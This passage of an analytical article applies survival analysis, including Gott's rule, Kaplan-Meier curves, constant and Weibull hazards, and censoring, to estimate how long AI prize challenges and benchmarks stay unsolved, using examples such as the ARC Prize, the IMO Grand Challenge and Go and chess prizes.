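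Caves gives the example of a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts. The prisoner wakes and sees that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly 10 remain. If the timer's display were broken, the prisoner could reasonably treat every point in the 30 minutes as equally likely, but reading the display makes that assumption irrelevant.

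In the notation of survival analysis, the correct forecast for something of known age t is

P(T − t > Y·t, given age t) = S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

The survival function S describes the forecaster's prior beliefs about lifetimes. Reaching age t rules out the shorter lifetimes and leaves the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged. The resulting probability equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S falls as 1/t, a Pareto curve with exponent 1. The probability density of the total lifetime then falls as 1/T². Caves shows that this density suits a forecaster who cannot identify any typical time scale for the thing in question, in the past or the future.

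The choice of density can change the forecast a great deal. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves calculates that a constant hazard of one in 60 per year would give 13%. A hazard that falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule requires, would give about 30%.

To test whether Gott believed his own forecasts, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and chose the six older than ten. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 against each of them at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, so by his own rule Gott could have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), a follow-up to the original critique, reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

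Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. Both men can be right about the dogs, because Gott is describing the whole sample and Caves is describing dogs of a particular age. A forecaster who wants to know about one challenge, and knows when it was declared, is in the same position as Caves's bettor.

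### The Bayesian version

Gott also defends the rule with a Bayesian derivation, which he adopted from a critic named Buch. It starts with a *Jeffreys prior*, a density proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime. This prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100. If the observer arrives at a random moment in the lifetime, the chance of finding the thing at any particular age up to T is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for lifetimes longer than the present age t. The chance that the total lifetime exceeds (1 + Y)t is then 1/(1 + Y), as before.

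Caves replies that this calculation leaves out a factor. Suppose that half of all challenges last 10 years and half last 40, and that their start dates are spread evenly over time. If a forecaster learns that one of them has reached age 5, the odds between the two lifetimes should stay even, because every challenge of either kind reaches that age. The Buch-Gott calculation makes the shorter lifetime four times as likely, because it uses only the ratio of 1/10 to 1/40. But at any given moment, four times as many of the longer challenges are in progress, and including this factor makes the odds even again.

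Gott accepts the correction when the forecaster has data on lifetimes, but not when they start from complete ignorance. He uses a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tram numbered 100. With a Jeffreys prior, there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 trams. A person's home town is likely to be larger than a random town, since more people live in large towns, which corresponds to Caves's missing factor. But Gott shows that if the traveller doesn't know how large towns typically are, allowing for this effect leaves the prior proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of trams.

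Gott and Caves disagree less about the mathematics than they seem to. Gott's 1/T describes the lifetimes of things that an observer finds in progress, while Caves's 1/T² describes the lifetimes of all such things, including those no one finds in progress. Caves notes that the two assumptions lead to the same forecast. They still disagree about whether a forecaster ever knows little enough to use either assumption.

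### How much does the forecaster know?

*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Monton and Kierland, 2006) defends a more modest version of Gott's claim. In one example, a visitor to a park of geysers knows nothing about how long geysers erupt, but a clock beside each one shows how long it has been going. If one has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years, it seems natural to expect the second to continue for longer. Monton and Kierland conclude that a greater age often makes a longer future more likely, though not in every case or always by the amount Gott's formula gives.

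They think Caves is uncharitable in treating the rule as universal, because Gott says that evidence about lifetimes should override it. Their best argument for the Jeffreys prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who showed that it is the only prior that makes forecasts independent of both the date of the visit and the unit of time. A visitor who misreads the clock, and then finds that the geyser has been erupting for ten years instead of ten minutes, should be willing to keep the same numbers in the forecast and just change minutes to years.

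Few people would accept a forecast from age alone for an AI challenge, because the median rule fails for very young challenges. Anyone who knows that researchers need time to read a benchmark's questions and run a model already has a rough time scale in mind. Caves says that having such a time scale rules out using the formula by itself.

Sober goes further and argues that the assumption of a random moment is itself an empirical claim. Gott's rule implies that one in forty repressive regimes that are now 50 years old will last more than another 1,950 years, and Sober doubts that history supports this. He also cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's evidence that, within a group of related organisms, the chance that a genus or family dies out does not depend on its age. When data are missing, Sober advises collecting some. Monton and Kierland reply that this doesn't help when data are hard to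 get or when someone needs a forecast before the data arrive. Their reply is weaker for AI challenges, since many past ones have known start and end dates.

A little information can be enough to improve on a forecast made from age alone. In 1996, the science journalist James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott gave a 95% chance that the team would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077, if it still existed (Glanz, 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). Dividing and multiplying the 79-year drought by 39 gives this range of about 2 to 3,081 years.

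The White Sox won in 2005, nine years after the forecast, and Gott counts this as a success. Caves points out that Gott's rule gave only a 10% chance of a win by then, while assuming that each of about 30 clubs had an equal chance every year would have given 26%. The equal-chance forecast uses only the number of clubs, not the length of the drought. Its median wait is about 20 years from any starting point, compared with 79 years under Gott's rule in 1996. One win is weak evidence, but it favours the equal-chance forecast by a factor of about two and a half.

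Gott's figures for Bill Clinton's presidency show a similar gain from extra information. In May 1993, Clinton had been in office for 127 days.

| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Constitutional rules, elections and risks such as death or resignation | 226 to 2,796 days |

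Clinton left office after another 2,795 days, so all three ranges were right, though the narrowest was right by only one day. Gott compares the first range to a blurred telescope image, which a better telescope can sharpen without proving it wrong. He recommends the age rule mainly when no better data exist, as with the future of the human species.

### Calibrated but inaccurate

A forecast is *calibrated* if events with a stated probability of 50% happen half the time. Ord shows that using age as an estimate of remaining lifetime is calibrated in this sense even for human beings, whose hazard rises steeply with age. If we make this estimate for each person in every year of their life, it is too low before the midpoint of the life, when age is less than the time remaining, and too high afterwards. Each life contributes equally to both kinds of error, however long people live.

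The estimates can still be very poor. If everyone lived to exactly 80, half the estimates would be too low and half too high, but the average error would be 40 years. Someone who knew the typical lifespan would make no error.

The same thing happens with challenges that have a constant hazard of 5% a year. Gott's rule gives each challenge a 50% chance of staying open for as long as it already has, but the true chance depends heavily on its age.

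| Age when somebody asks | Median remaining lifetime under Gott's rule | True median remaining lifetime | True chance of lasting as long again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 13.9 years | 90% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 13.9 years | 78% |
| 14 years | 14 years | 13.9 years | 50% |
| 40 years | 40 years | 13.9 years | 14% |

If people declare new challenges at a steady rate, the last column averages exactly 50% over all the challenges open at a random moment. The rule predicts solutions too late for old challenges and too early for young ones, and these errors balance. Its average error is 20 years, compared with 13.9 for a forecaster who always gives the true median.

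Gott's success rate with world leaders is therefore poor evidence that the rule works for a leader, or a challenge, of a particular age. A better check would be to group the cases by age and see whether about half of each group last as long again. Ord points out that age is both a calibrated and an accurate estimate only when lifetimes follow the Pareto curve with exponent 1.

### When do people ask?

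Even calibration depends on people asking at random moments. Gott warns against using the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland give the example of a tour bus that takes visitors to a geyser just as it starts to erupt. The visitors would see the first few minutes of the eruption whether it lasted an hour or years, so they can't use its young age to judge how long it will last. If the bus had passed the geyser by chance just after the eruption started, the young age would have been evidence for a short eruption.

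The launch of a benchmark is much like the bus tour. The creators announce the benchmark, journalists write about it, and people ask how long it will last because it is new. Interest may rise again when a new model does unexpectedly well and a solution looks close. The age rule is least reliable in these two periods. The Riemann hypothesis shows how much a forecast depends on when someone asks for it.

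| Year of asking | Age | 50% range for the remaining lifetime | 95% range | Actual remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | 4 years | 1.3 to 12 years | 0.1 to 156 years | 163 years |
| 1900 | 41 years | 14 to 123 years | 1.1 to 1,599 years | 126 years |
| 1940 | 81 years | 27 to 243 years | 2.1 to 3,159 years | 86 years |
| 1993 | 134 years | 45 to 402 years | 3.4 to 5,226 years | 33 years |
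| 2024 | 165 years | 55 to 495 years | 4.2 to 6,435 years | 2 years |

The 95% range was right for anyone who asked between early 1864 and about September 2022. But many people who wondered when a *machine* would prove the hypothesis probably asked later, once AI systems had begun to look capable of serious mathematics. The Metaculus question about AI and the Millennium Problems, for example, dates from 2024. The range was wrong for all of these people, although it should be wrong only one time in twenty.

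How often the 95% range fails across AI challenges depends on how strongly forecasts cluster near the start and end of a challenge's life. If 30% of forecasts were made in the first fortieth of that life and another 30% in the last fortieth, the range would be right only 40% of the time. The rule's median would still look calibrated, because equal numbers of forecasts would be made too early and too late.

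Some bursts of interest come in the middle of a problem's life. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that every year people claimed to have proved the hypothesis and were almost always wrong. Such false alarms could prompt questions at any age. In 2024, when ARC-AGI was five years old and progress on it had been slowing, Gott's rule would have given even odds of another five years, but o3-preview solved it that December. The question came late in the challenge's life, even though the people asking it saw no sign that a solution was close.

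One way to avoid the clustering is to choose a date for reasons unrelated to any challenge and list everything open on that date, as Gott did with the plays. This would still not guarantee calibration. Caves shows that Gott's result for a group of unknown ages also requires that things be equally likely to start at any time and that their lifetimes not depend on when they start.

The rate at which new AI challenges appear and the time they stay unsolved may well both change. Suppose that every challenge lasts four years, but the number of new ones doubles every two years. At any moment, two thirds of the open challenges will be in the first half of their lives, so their age will underestimate their remaining lifetime. If newer challenges also have shorter lifetimes than older ones, this pushes the error in the opposite direction.

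## How are lifetimes estimated when many challenges are still open?

Sober advised forecasters without data on lifetimes to collect some. Prizes make this possible for AI challenges, because their organisers usually publish a start date and say in advance what would win. But some prizes are still open and others closed without a winner, so a forecaster can't simply average their lifetimes. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and their methods also work for prizes.

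### Thirteen prizes and competitions

People who pick challenges from memory tend to pick ones that were famously solved, so the choice needs a rule. A challenge qualifies here if someone offered a prize or ran a public competition for it, with a known start date and a winning criterion set before anyone met it. Its lifetime starts when the prize or competition is announced and ends when an entrant first meets the criterion. If the organisers replace the task with a harder one, the new task counts as a separate challenge. Challenges chosen this way may not be representative of AI challenges in general.

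Two of the oldest rows are for chess and Go. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize in 1980 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion, according to Peterson (1997). IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and its three creators shared the money, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. The championships that offered the Ing prize for Go began in 1985, as computer-go.info's *Ing 1985* records. According to Smart Games, the top prize was NT$40 million, more than a million US dollars, for beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match, and the offer was open only through 2000. Nobody had claimed the prize when the offer lapsed.

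DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2003. Mani (2021) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* that no vehicle finished in 2004, but five completed the 132-mile course in 2005, and a Stanford team won the $2 million first prize. DARPA then announced a race through city traffic, the Urban Challenge, which a Carnegie Mellon vehicle won in 2007.

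The dates in four more rows are widely documented. Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for predictions of film ratings that were 10% more accurate than its own, and the winning entry came in 2009. The Loebner grand prize was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a conversation that included sound and pictures. It was still unclaimed after the last contest, in 2019. RoboCup, a robot football tournament that began in 1997, aims to field a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. The software company Nuance announced a prize for it in 2014, but no program came close to the required score of about 90% at the only contest, in 2016.

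The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, accounts for two rows. The first is the IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of mathematicians and computer scientists launched in 2019. According to its website, the goal is to build an AI that can win a gold medal, and under the proposed rules it would read the problems in Lean and answer with proofs that Lean can check. The second is the AIMO Prize, whose launch its website dates to November 2023. It offers a grand prize of $5 million for a publicly shared model that reaches gold-medal standard on problems in ordinary mathematical language. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* reports that the competition had awarded a little over $2.5 million in 2026 by July, which is too little to include the grand prize.

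The ARC Prize provides three rows because its organisers have replaced the puzzles twice. The grand prize for the first two versions required a score of 85% on hidden puzzles, under strict hardware limits. In the 2025 contest, the top score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, the top score was 91.25% and four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that opened in March 2026, remains unclaimed.

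Some well-known challenges fail the rule. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, is scored but has no pass mark, so any end date would depend on a threshold chosen later. Most of Reddy's 1988 grand challenges had neither a prize nor a precise criterion. Reddy did set a target for the accident-avoiding car, which was to cut the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90%. Mani finds that deaths per mile in the United States fell by 51% between 1988 and 2018, but airbags and seat belts were partly responsible.

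| Challenge | Start | End, or last date known to be open | Years | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | November 2024 | 0.4 | Replaced, unsolved |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | December 2026 | 0.7 | Open |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | May 2006 | November 2007 | 1.5 | Solved |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | December 2026 | 1.7 | Solved |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | July 2014 | July 2016 | 2.0 | Withdrawn, unsolved |
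| DARPA Grand Challenge | February 2003 | October 2005 | 2.6 | Solved |
| AIMO grand prize | November 2023 | July 2026 | 2.7 | Open when last confirmed |
| Netflix Prize | October 2006 | July 2009 | 2.8 | Solved |
| IMO Grand Challenge | 2019 | July 2025 | 6 | Disputed |
| Ing prize (Go) | 1985 | 2000 | 15 | Expired, unsolved |
| Fredkin Prize (chess) | 1980 | May 1997 | 17 | Solved |
| Loebner grand prize | 1990 | 2019 | 29 | Ended, unsolved |
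| RoboCup 2050 goal | 1997 | December 2026 | 29 | Open |

The estimates in the rest of this section are calculations from this table, not published figures. The starting assumption is that the IMO Grand Challenge was unsolved in July 2025, when one of the people behind it last confirmed this.

### Why averaging the solved cases fails

The five solved challenges lasted 1.5, 1.7, 2.6, 2.8 and 17 years, with a mean of 5.1 years and a median of 2.6. As with the mathematical conjectures, these averages make lifetimes look too short because they leave out the unsolved cases. Loebner and RoboCup each went 29 years without a winner, and the Ing prize went 15. The bias is worst for recent challenges, because any prize announced in 2024 that has already been solved must have lasted less than three years.

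Treating the other eight as solved on their last known date would also be wrong. The mean would rise to 8.5 years, but ARC-AGI-3, which is still open, would be counted as a challenge that lasted eight months.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve, step by step

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. Their method never asks how long an unsolved challenge will last. It goes through the ages at which solutions occurred and asks what share of the challenges still under observation at each age were solved then. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) gives the formula:

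S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all solution ages tⱼ up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of challenges solved at age tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number "at risk", meaning open and under observation just before that age. A censored challenge counts in nⱼ while it is under observation, then drops out without lowering the curve.

All 13 challenges are at risk at the start. ARC-AGI-1 drops out at 0.4 years and ARC-AGI-3 at 0.7, so 11 remain when the Urban Challenge is solved at 1.5. That solution lowers the survival curve to 10/11, or 91%. Ten challenges are at risk when ARC-AGI-2 is solved at 1.7 years, so the 91% is multiplied by 9/10. The Winograd challenge then drops out before the next solution, and the calculation continues in the same way.

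| Age in years | Challenge solved | At risk | Multiply by | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | DARPA Urban Challenge | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 1.7 | ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 9/10 | 82% |
| 2.6 | DARPA Grand Challenge | 8 | 7/8 | 72% |
| 2.8 | Netflix Prize | 6 | 5/6 | 60% |
| 17 | Fredkin Prize | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The estimated median lifetime is 17 years, the age at which the curve first falls to one half or below. That is more than six times the median of the solved cases alone. After 17 years the curve stays at 40%, because no challenge was solved at a later age. Survival beyond 29 years can't be estimated from the curve, because there are no challenges left to observe at those ages.

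Each step in the curve is based on very few challenges, and the later steps on the fewest. The chess result alone lowers the estimated share still unsolved by a third, because only Loebner and RoboCup were also still open at that age. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to estimate the standard error, adds up d/(n(n − d)) over the steps, takes the square root and multiplies it by S. Here d is the number of challenges solved at a step, n is the number still open and under observation just before it, and S is the estimated share still unsolved. The standard error is 16 percentage points at age three and 19 at age 17, so the 95% range for the share still unsolved after 17 years is roughly 2% to 78%.

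### A constant hazard

A forecaster who is willing to assume a constant hazard needs only two numbers. If the hazard is λ a year, a challenge solved at age t contributes a factor of λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, and one still unsolved at age t contributes e^(−λt). With d solutions and a total of E years under observation, the likelihood is

L(λ) = λᵈ · e^(−λE)

Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood, d/λ − E, to zero gives λ = d/E. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the solution rate is therefore the number of solutions divided by the total years of exposure, including the years for challenges that are still open.

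The table has five solutions in 110.4 years, so the estimated hazard is 4.5% a year and the median lifetime is 0.693/0.045, or about 15 years. Using the solved cases alone would give five solutions in 25.6 years, or 19.5% a year, which is more than four times as high.

The uncertainty comes mostly from having only five solutions. For a count of five random events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 1.6 to 11.7. Dividing both limits by 110.4 years gives a hazard between 1.5% and 10.6% a year, and a median lifetime between 7 and 47 years. Two more solutions would help only a little, since the range would still run from 0.4 to 2.1 times the estimate. It takes about a hundred solutions to reduce the error to about 20% either way. These ranges also assume that the rows are independent evidence, which is optimistic because three are versions of the ARC Prize and two concern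 the same mathematics contest.

Loebner and RoboCup account for more than half of the exposure. The hazard is 6.1% a year without RoboCup and 9.5% without either. RoboCup should arguably be left out, because its organisers set the goal for 2050 and there is no regular match against the human champions that a team could have won by surprise in 2005. But dropping a challenge because it was too ambitious to solve soon would bring back the bias toward short lifetimes.

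Ord notes that under a constant hazard, survival should take about a third as long to drop to 80% as to drop to 50%, which gives a quick check. On the Kaplan-Meier curve, survival falls below 80% at 2.6 years and below 50% at 17, a ratio of only 0.15. The early solutions came sooner than they would under a constant hazard.

### Does the hazard fall with age?

Four of the five solved challenges were solved before they were three years old. The 13 challenges spent a combined 29 years below that age, which gives a hazard of 13.6% a year. Only one was solved in the combined 81 years they spent above it, a hazard of 1.2% a year. At first sight, this drop looks like a strong Lindy effect.

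If the hazard were constant, about 27% of solutions should come in the first three years, and the chance that at least four out of five would do so is about 2%. But the three-year cutoff, which falls just after the Netflix solution, makes the evidence against a constant hazard look stronger than any other cutoff would. With a ten-year cutoff, the equivalent chance is 25%.

A Weibull model avoids the need for a cut. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) writes its survival function as

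S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ is the shape parameter. The hazard is (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1), so whenever the age doubles, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(κ−1). As before, a shape of 1 means a constant hazard.

The shape that best fits the table is 0.74, so the hazard falls by about 16% each time a challenge's age doubles. The 95% range, which contains every shape whose best fit is not much worse than this one, runs from 0.32 to 1.34. So few cases therefore cannot tell the shape from 1, or even rule out a rising hazard. The range matters most for old challenges:

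| Shape | Effect on the hazard when age doubles | Median lifetime of a new challenge | Median remaining lifetime at age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (lower limit) | Falls by 38% | 32 years | About 200 years |
| 0.74 (best fit) | Falls by 16% | 16 years | 25 years |
| 1 (constant) | No change | 15 years | 15 years |
| 1.34 (upper limit) | Rises by 27% | 16 years | 10 years |

Three of these four models give nearly the same forecast for a new challenge. For a challenge that has been open for 20 years, all four forecasts differ, ranging from ten years to two centuries. If the true shape parameter were 0.74, an analyst would need roughly 40 solved challenges to have a good chance of distinguishing it from 1.

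Even a precise estimate of the shape parameter below 1 could arise simply because easier challenges are solved first. City driving and film ratings may have been easier than a perfect imitation of human conversation from the day the prizes opened. After Ord proposed a half-life for AI agents, fits for leading models found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9, and Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that differences between tasks could likewise produce this result.

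### Moving one disputed date

In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 out of 42 points at that year's IMO, an officially graded gold-medal result. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier (Jiang 2025, *openai claiming gold medal results*). Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and neither was open source.

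In *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread started by Thaman (2025), members of the Lean community argued about whether this settled the IMO Grand Challenge. One participant suggested that the organisers could relax the open-source and Lean conditions, since official graders had checked the proofs and the formal rules were never finalised. Thaman replied that nobody can waive agreed criteria afterwards. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician involved in the challenge, wrote that its intent was "absolutely" to require proof assistants and open-source methods.

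Other results came closer to meeting one condition or the other. A start-up called Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Meiburg (2025) opened a discussion, *Harmonic*, in which another participant asked whether the company's system had been given the answers with the problem statements and only had to prove them. A year later, Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* reported that a DeepSeek model whose weights anyone can download had earned a gold-medal score on the 2026 problems. That result comes closer to meeting the openness condition, but the proofs were again not in Lean.

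Each reading gives the challenge a different end, and the estimates change as follows.

| Reading of the IMO Grand Challenge | Kaplan-Meier median | S(t) after 17 years | Constant hazard | Median under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved when last confirmed, July 2025 | 17 years | 40% | 4.5% a year | 15.3 years |
| Solved in July 2025 | 6 years | 32% | 5.4% a year | 12.8 years |
| Solved by an open model in 2026 | 7 years | 32% | 5.4% a year | 12.9 years |
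| Still open in December 2026 | 17 years | 40% | 4.5% a year | 15.4 years |

Counting one challenge as solved at age six lowers the Kaplan-Meier median from 17 years to 6. Five challenges were at risk at that age, so one solution cuts the curve by a fifth, from 60% to 48%. Without it, there are no solutions between three and 17 years, and the curve stays above half until 17. The constant hazard changes by only a fifth because it depends on the total number of solutions, not on where the curve crosses one half. The result of Ord's check also reverses, since a six-year median gives a ratio of 0.43, which is above a third instead of far below it. The best-fitting Weibull shape hardly changes, from 0.74 to 0.78.

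The disputed date matters less for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about six months before the prize results, but that model ran without the prize's hardware limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had to compress its language model to fit on four graphics processors, with no internet access and twelve hours for the whole test. If the June score counted as the solution, ARC-AGI-2 would have lasted 1.2 years instead of 1.7. The Kaplan-Meier curve would be the same from 1.7 years onwards, because no challenge drops out between those two ages, and the constant hazard would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

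The hardware limits matter more for ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, and 70.3% with the standard set-up. The best entry in the prize competition scored 72.56%. This challenge would probably count as solved in a table of what AI can do at any price.

### Prizes that end without a winner

RoboCup and ARC-AGI-3 are censored only because the table stops in December 2026, which *KAPLAN* (2026), a paper on survival models, calls administrative censoring. Four of the 13 challenges in the table closed unsolved for other reasons. The sponsors of the Ing prize, for example, chose to end it, and they might have decided differently if programs had been close to winning.

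The Kaplan-Meier method treats both kinds alike, assuming that challenges that drop out would have faced the same hazard as those that remain. *NeuralSurv* (2025) states formally that the censoring time must be independent of the event time among cases with the same known characteristics. Go probably violated this condition. computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* reports that Wulu, the winner of the last contest, lost all three of its games against local youngsters despite a nine-stone handicap, an enormous head start. A prize that lapses while programs are still that weak is likely to cover a harder problem than average, so dropping it makes the estimated hazard too high at later ages. The first ARC puzzles may have biased the estimate in the opposite direction, because o3-preview solved a similar set a month after their prize contest closed, though with far more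 computing power than the rules allowed.

One could instead keep following the task after the prize is gone. In January 2016, *Man vs machine* (Dunham, 2016) reported a program's first victory over a professional Go player. Later that year, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, enough wins for a best-of-seven match. Measured this way, the Go challenge lasted 31 years. The table would then have six solutions in 126.4 years, giving a constant hazard of 4.7%, almost the same as before.

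A forecaster may also want to know the chance that anyone will ever win a particular prize. Withdrawal of the prize is then a *competing outcome*, an event that makes a win impossible. *Split the Labor* (2026) warns that a yes-or-no prediction of success lumps together failed and unresolved cases. For each time window, its model instead gives separate probabilities of success, failure and survival into the next window.

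The Aalen-Johansen estimator, which *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) dates to 1978, estimates the probability that a prize has been won by a given age without assuming any particular shape for the hazard. At each age, it multiplies the chance that a prize is still on offer by the share of remaining prizes won at that age, then adds the result to the running total. ARC-AGI-1 is withdrawn first, when 13 prizes are at risk, so the chance of still being on offer falls to 12/13, or 92.3%. At 1.5 years, one of the 11 remaining prizes is won, which adds 92.3%/11, or 8.4%, to the probability of a win.

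By age 17, the probability is 47% that somebody has won the prize, 28% that the organisers have withdrawn it, and about 25% that it is still on offer. The Kaplan-Meier curve gives a higher probability of a solution by that age, 60%, because it is calculated as if organisers never withdrew prizes. The 47% is more useful for betting on whether a prize will be paid, while the 60% is closer to what a forecaster of AI progress wants, provided that withdrawn challenges are no harder or easier than the others.

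### Challenges that join the list late

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in November 2019, but the ARC Prize did not adopt them until June 2024. The table counts their age from the later date. If it counted from publication, the puzzles would have entered the table having already survived 4.6 years, which statisticians call *late entry*, or left truncation.

If someone had solved the puzzles in 2021, nobody would have had a reason to offer a prize for them in 2024, and they would not have appeared in the table. These data therefore could not include a solution from the puzzles' first 4.6 years, and counting those years as exposure would make the hazard look too low. The chess challenge was already 30 years old when Fredkin offered the prize, if it began in 1950, when Claude Shannon published a method for programming a computer to play. Adding the early years of both challenges to the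 exposure would lower the constant hazard from 4.5% to 3.4% a year.

The remedy is to count each challenge as at risk only from the age at which it joined. For the constant hazard, this restores the original five solutions in 110.4 years, so the choice of start date no longer matters. The Kaplan-Meier curve does change, because the chess solution now comes at age 47 instead of 17. Chess and the first ARC puzzles are absent from the early steps, and the curve reaches 55% at age three instead of 60%. At age 47, chess is the only challenge at risk, so its solution drops the curve to zero. The estimate is formally correct but useless at that age, because it implies that no AI challenge can last longer than 47 years.

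Ignoring late entry can also hide a Lindy effect. The wrongly added years are all at young ages and necessarily contain no solutions, so they lower the estimated hazard for young challenges without affecting the estimate for old ones. A falling hazard can then appear constant, or even rising. This bias is most serious for lists of famous unsolved problems, since a problem usually has to stay unsolved for years before it becomes famous. Estimating lifetimes from such a list requires knowing both when each problem was first posed and when it joined the list.

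## Do older AI benchmarks hold out longer?

Thirteen prizes are too few to show whether the hazard falls with age, but there are far more benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks, aged one month to nine and a half years, for *saturation*, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but the difference was much smaller than a constant hazard would produce.

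### How the study measures saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are both too close together to separate statistically and near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close together but not near that maximum, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a better model may still pull ahead.

Their saturation index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test questions n:

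index = exp(−(Δ/SE)²), where Δ = s₁ − s₅ and SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

SE is the estimated uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This gap of one percentage point is small compared with the SE of 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92.

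An ordinary standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results. With the ordinary formula, the uncertainty for MATH-500 drops to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. They found that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of five, under the ordinary formula, although the ranking barely changes. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the study's headline result that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation.

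Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the index from several properties at once. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects. Citation counts added little once the regression included age. Neither private test questions nor open-ended answers showed a reliable benefit, though only four of the benchmarks were private. The effect of test-set size is partly built into the index, because the same gap between models counts for more when the test set is larger.

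The effect of age on saturation is weak evidence for or against the Lindy effect. If benchmarks stay saturated, the saturated share of any group can only grow as the group gets older, whether the hazard is rising, constant or falling. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how quickly the share grows.

### A snapshot without dates

Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend across age groups was not statistically significant.

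The study observed each benchmark only once, so it shows whether a benchmark had been saturated by a certain age, but not when. A six-year-old benchmark that is now saturated could have been saturated at any age up to six. Statisticians call such observations *current status data*. The Kaplan-Meier method can't be used here because it needs the age at each event, but the share of benchmarks saturated at different ages can still be compared with what a constant hazard would predict.

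Suppose a typical benchmark is 12 months old in the younger group, the midpoint of its range, and 72 months old in the older group. If 42.9% saturate in the first 12 months, 57.1% remain. At a constant hazard, the same fraction survives each further year, so 0.571⁶, or 3.5%, would remain unsaturated after six years. About 96% of the older benchmarks should therefore be saturated, but the study found 54.5%.

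The assumed ages don't explain this gap. The study doesn't report typical ages for the two groups, but 72 months is a cautious assumption for the older group. Using 87 months, the midpoint between 60 and 114, would raise the prediction to 98%. Even if every younger benchmark were 24 months old and every older one 60, the prediction would be 75%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because a constant hazard that produced 54.5% after six years would produce only 12% after one, far below 42.9%.

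Several processes could produce the observed shares, and they lead to very different forecasts for a six-year-old benchmark that is still unsaturated. The figures below are calculated from the two shares and the assumed ages, supposing that each process acts alone.

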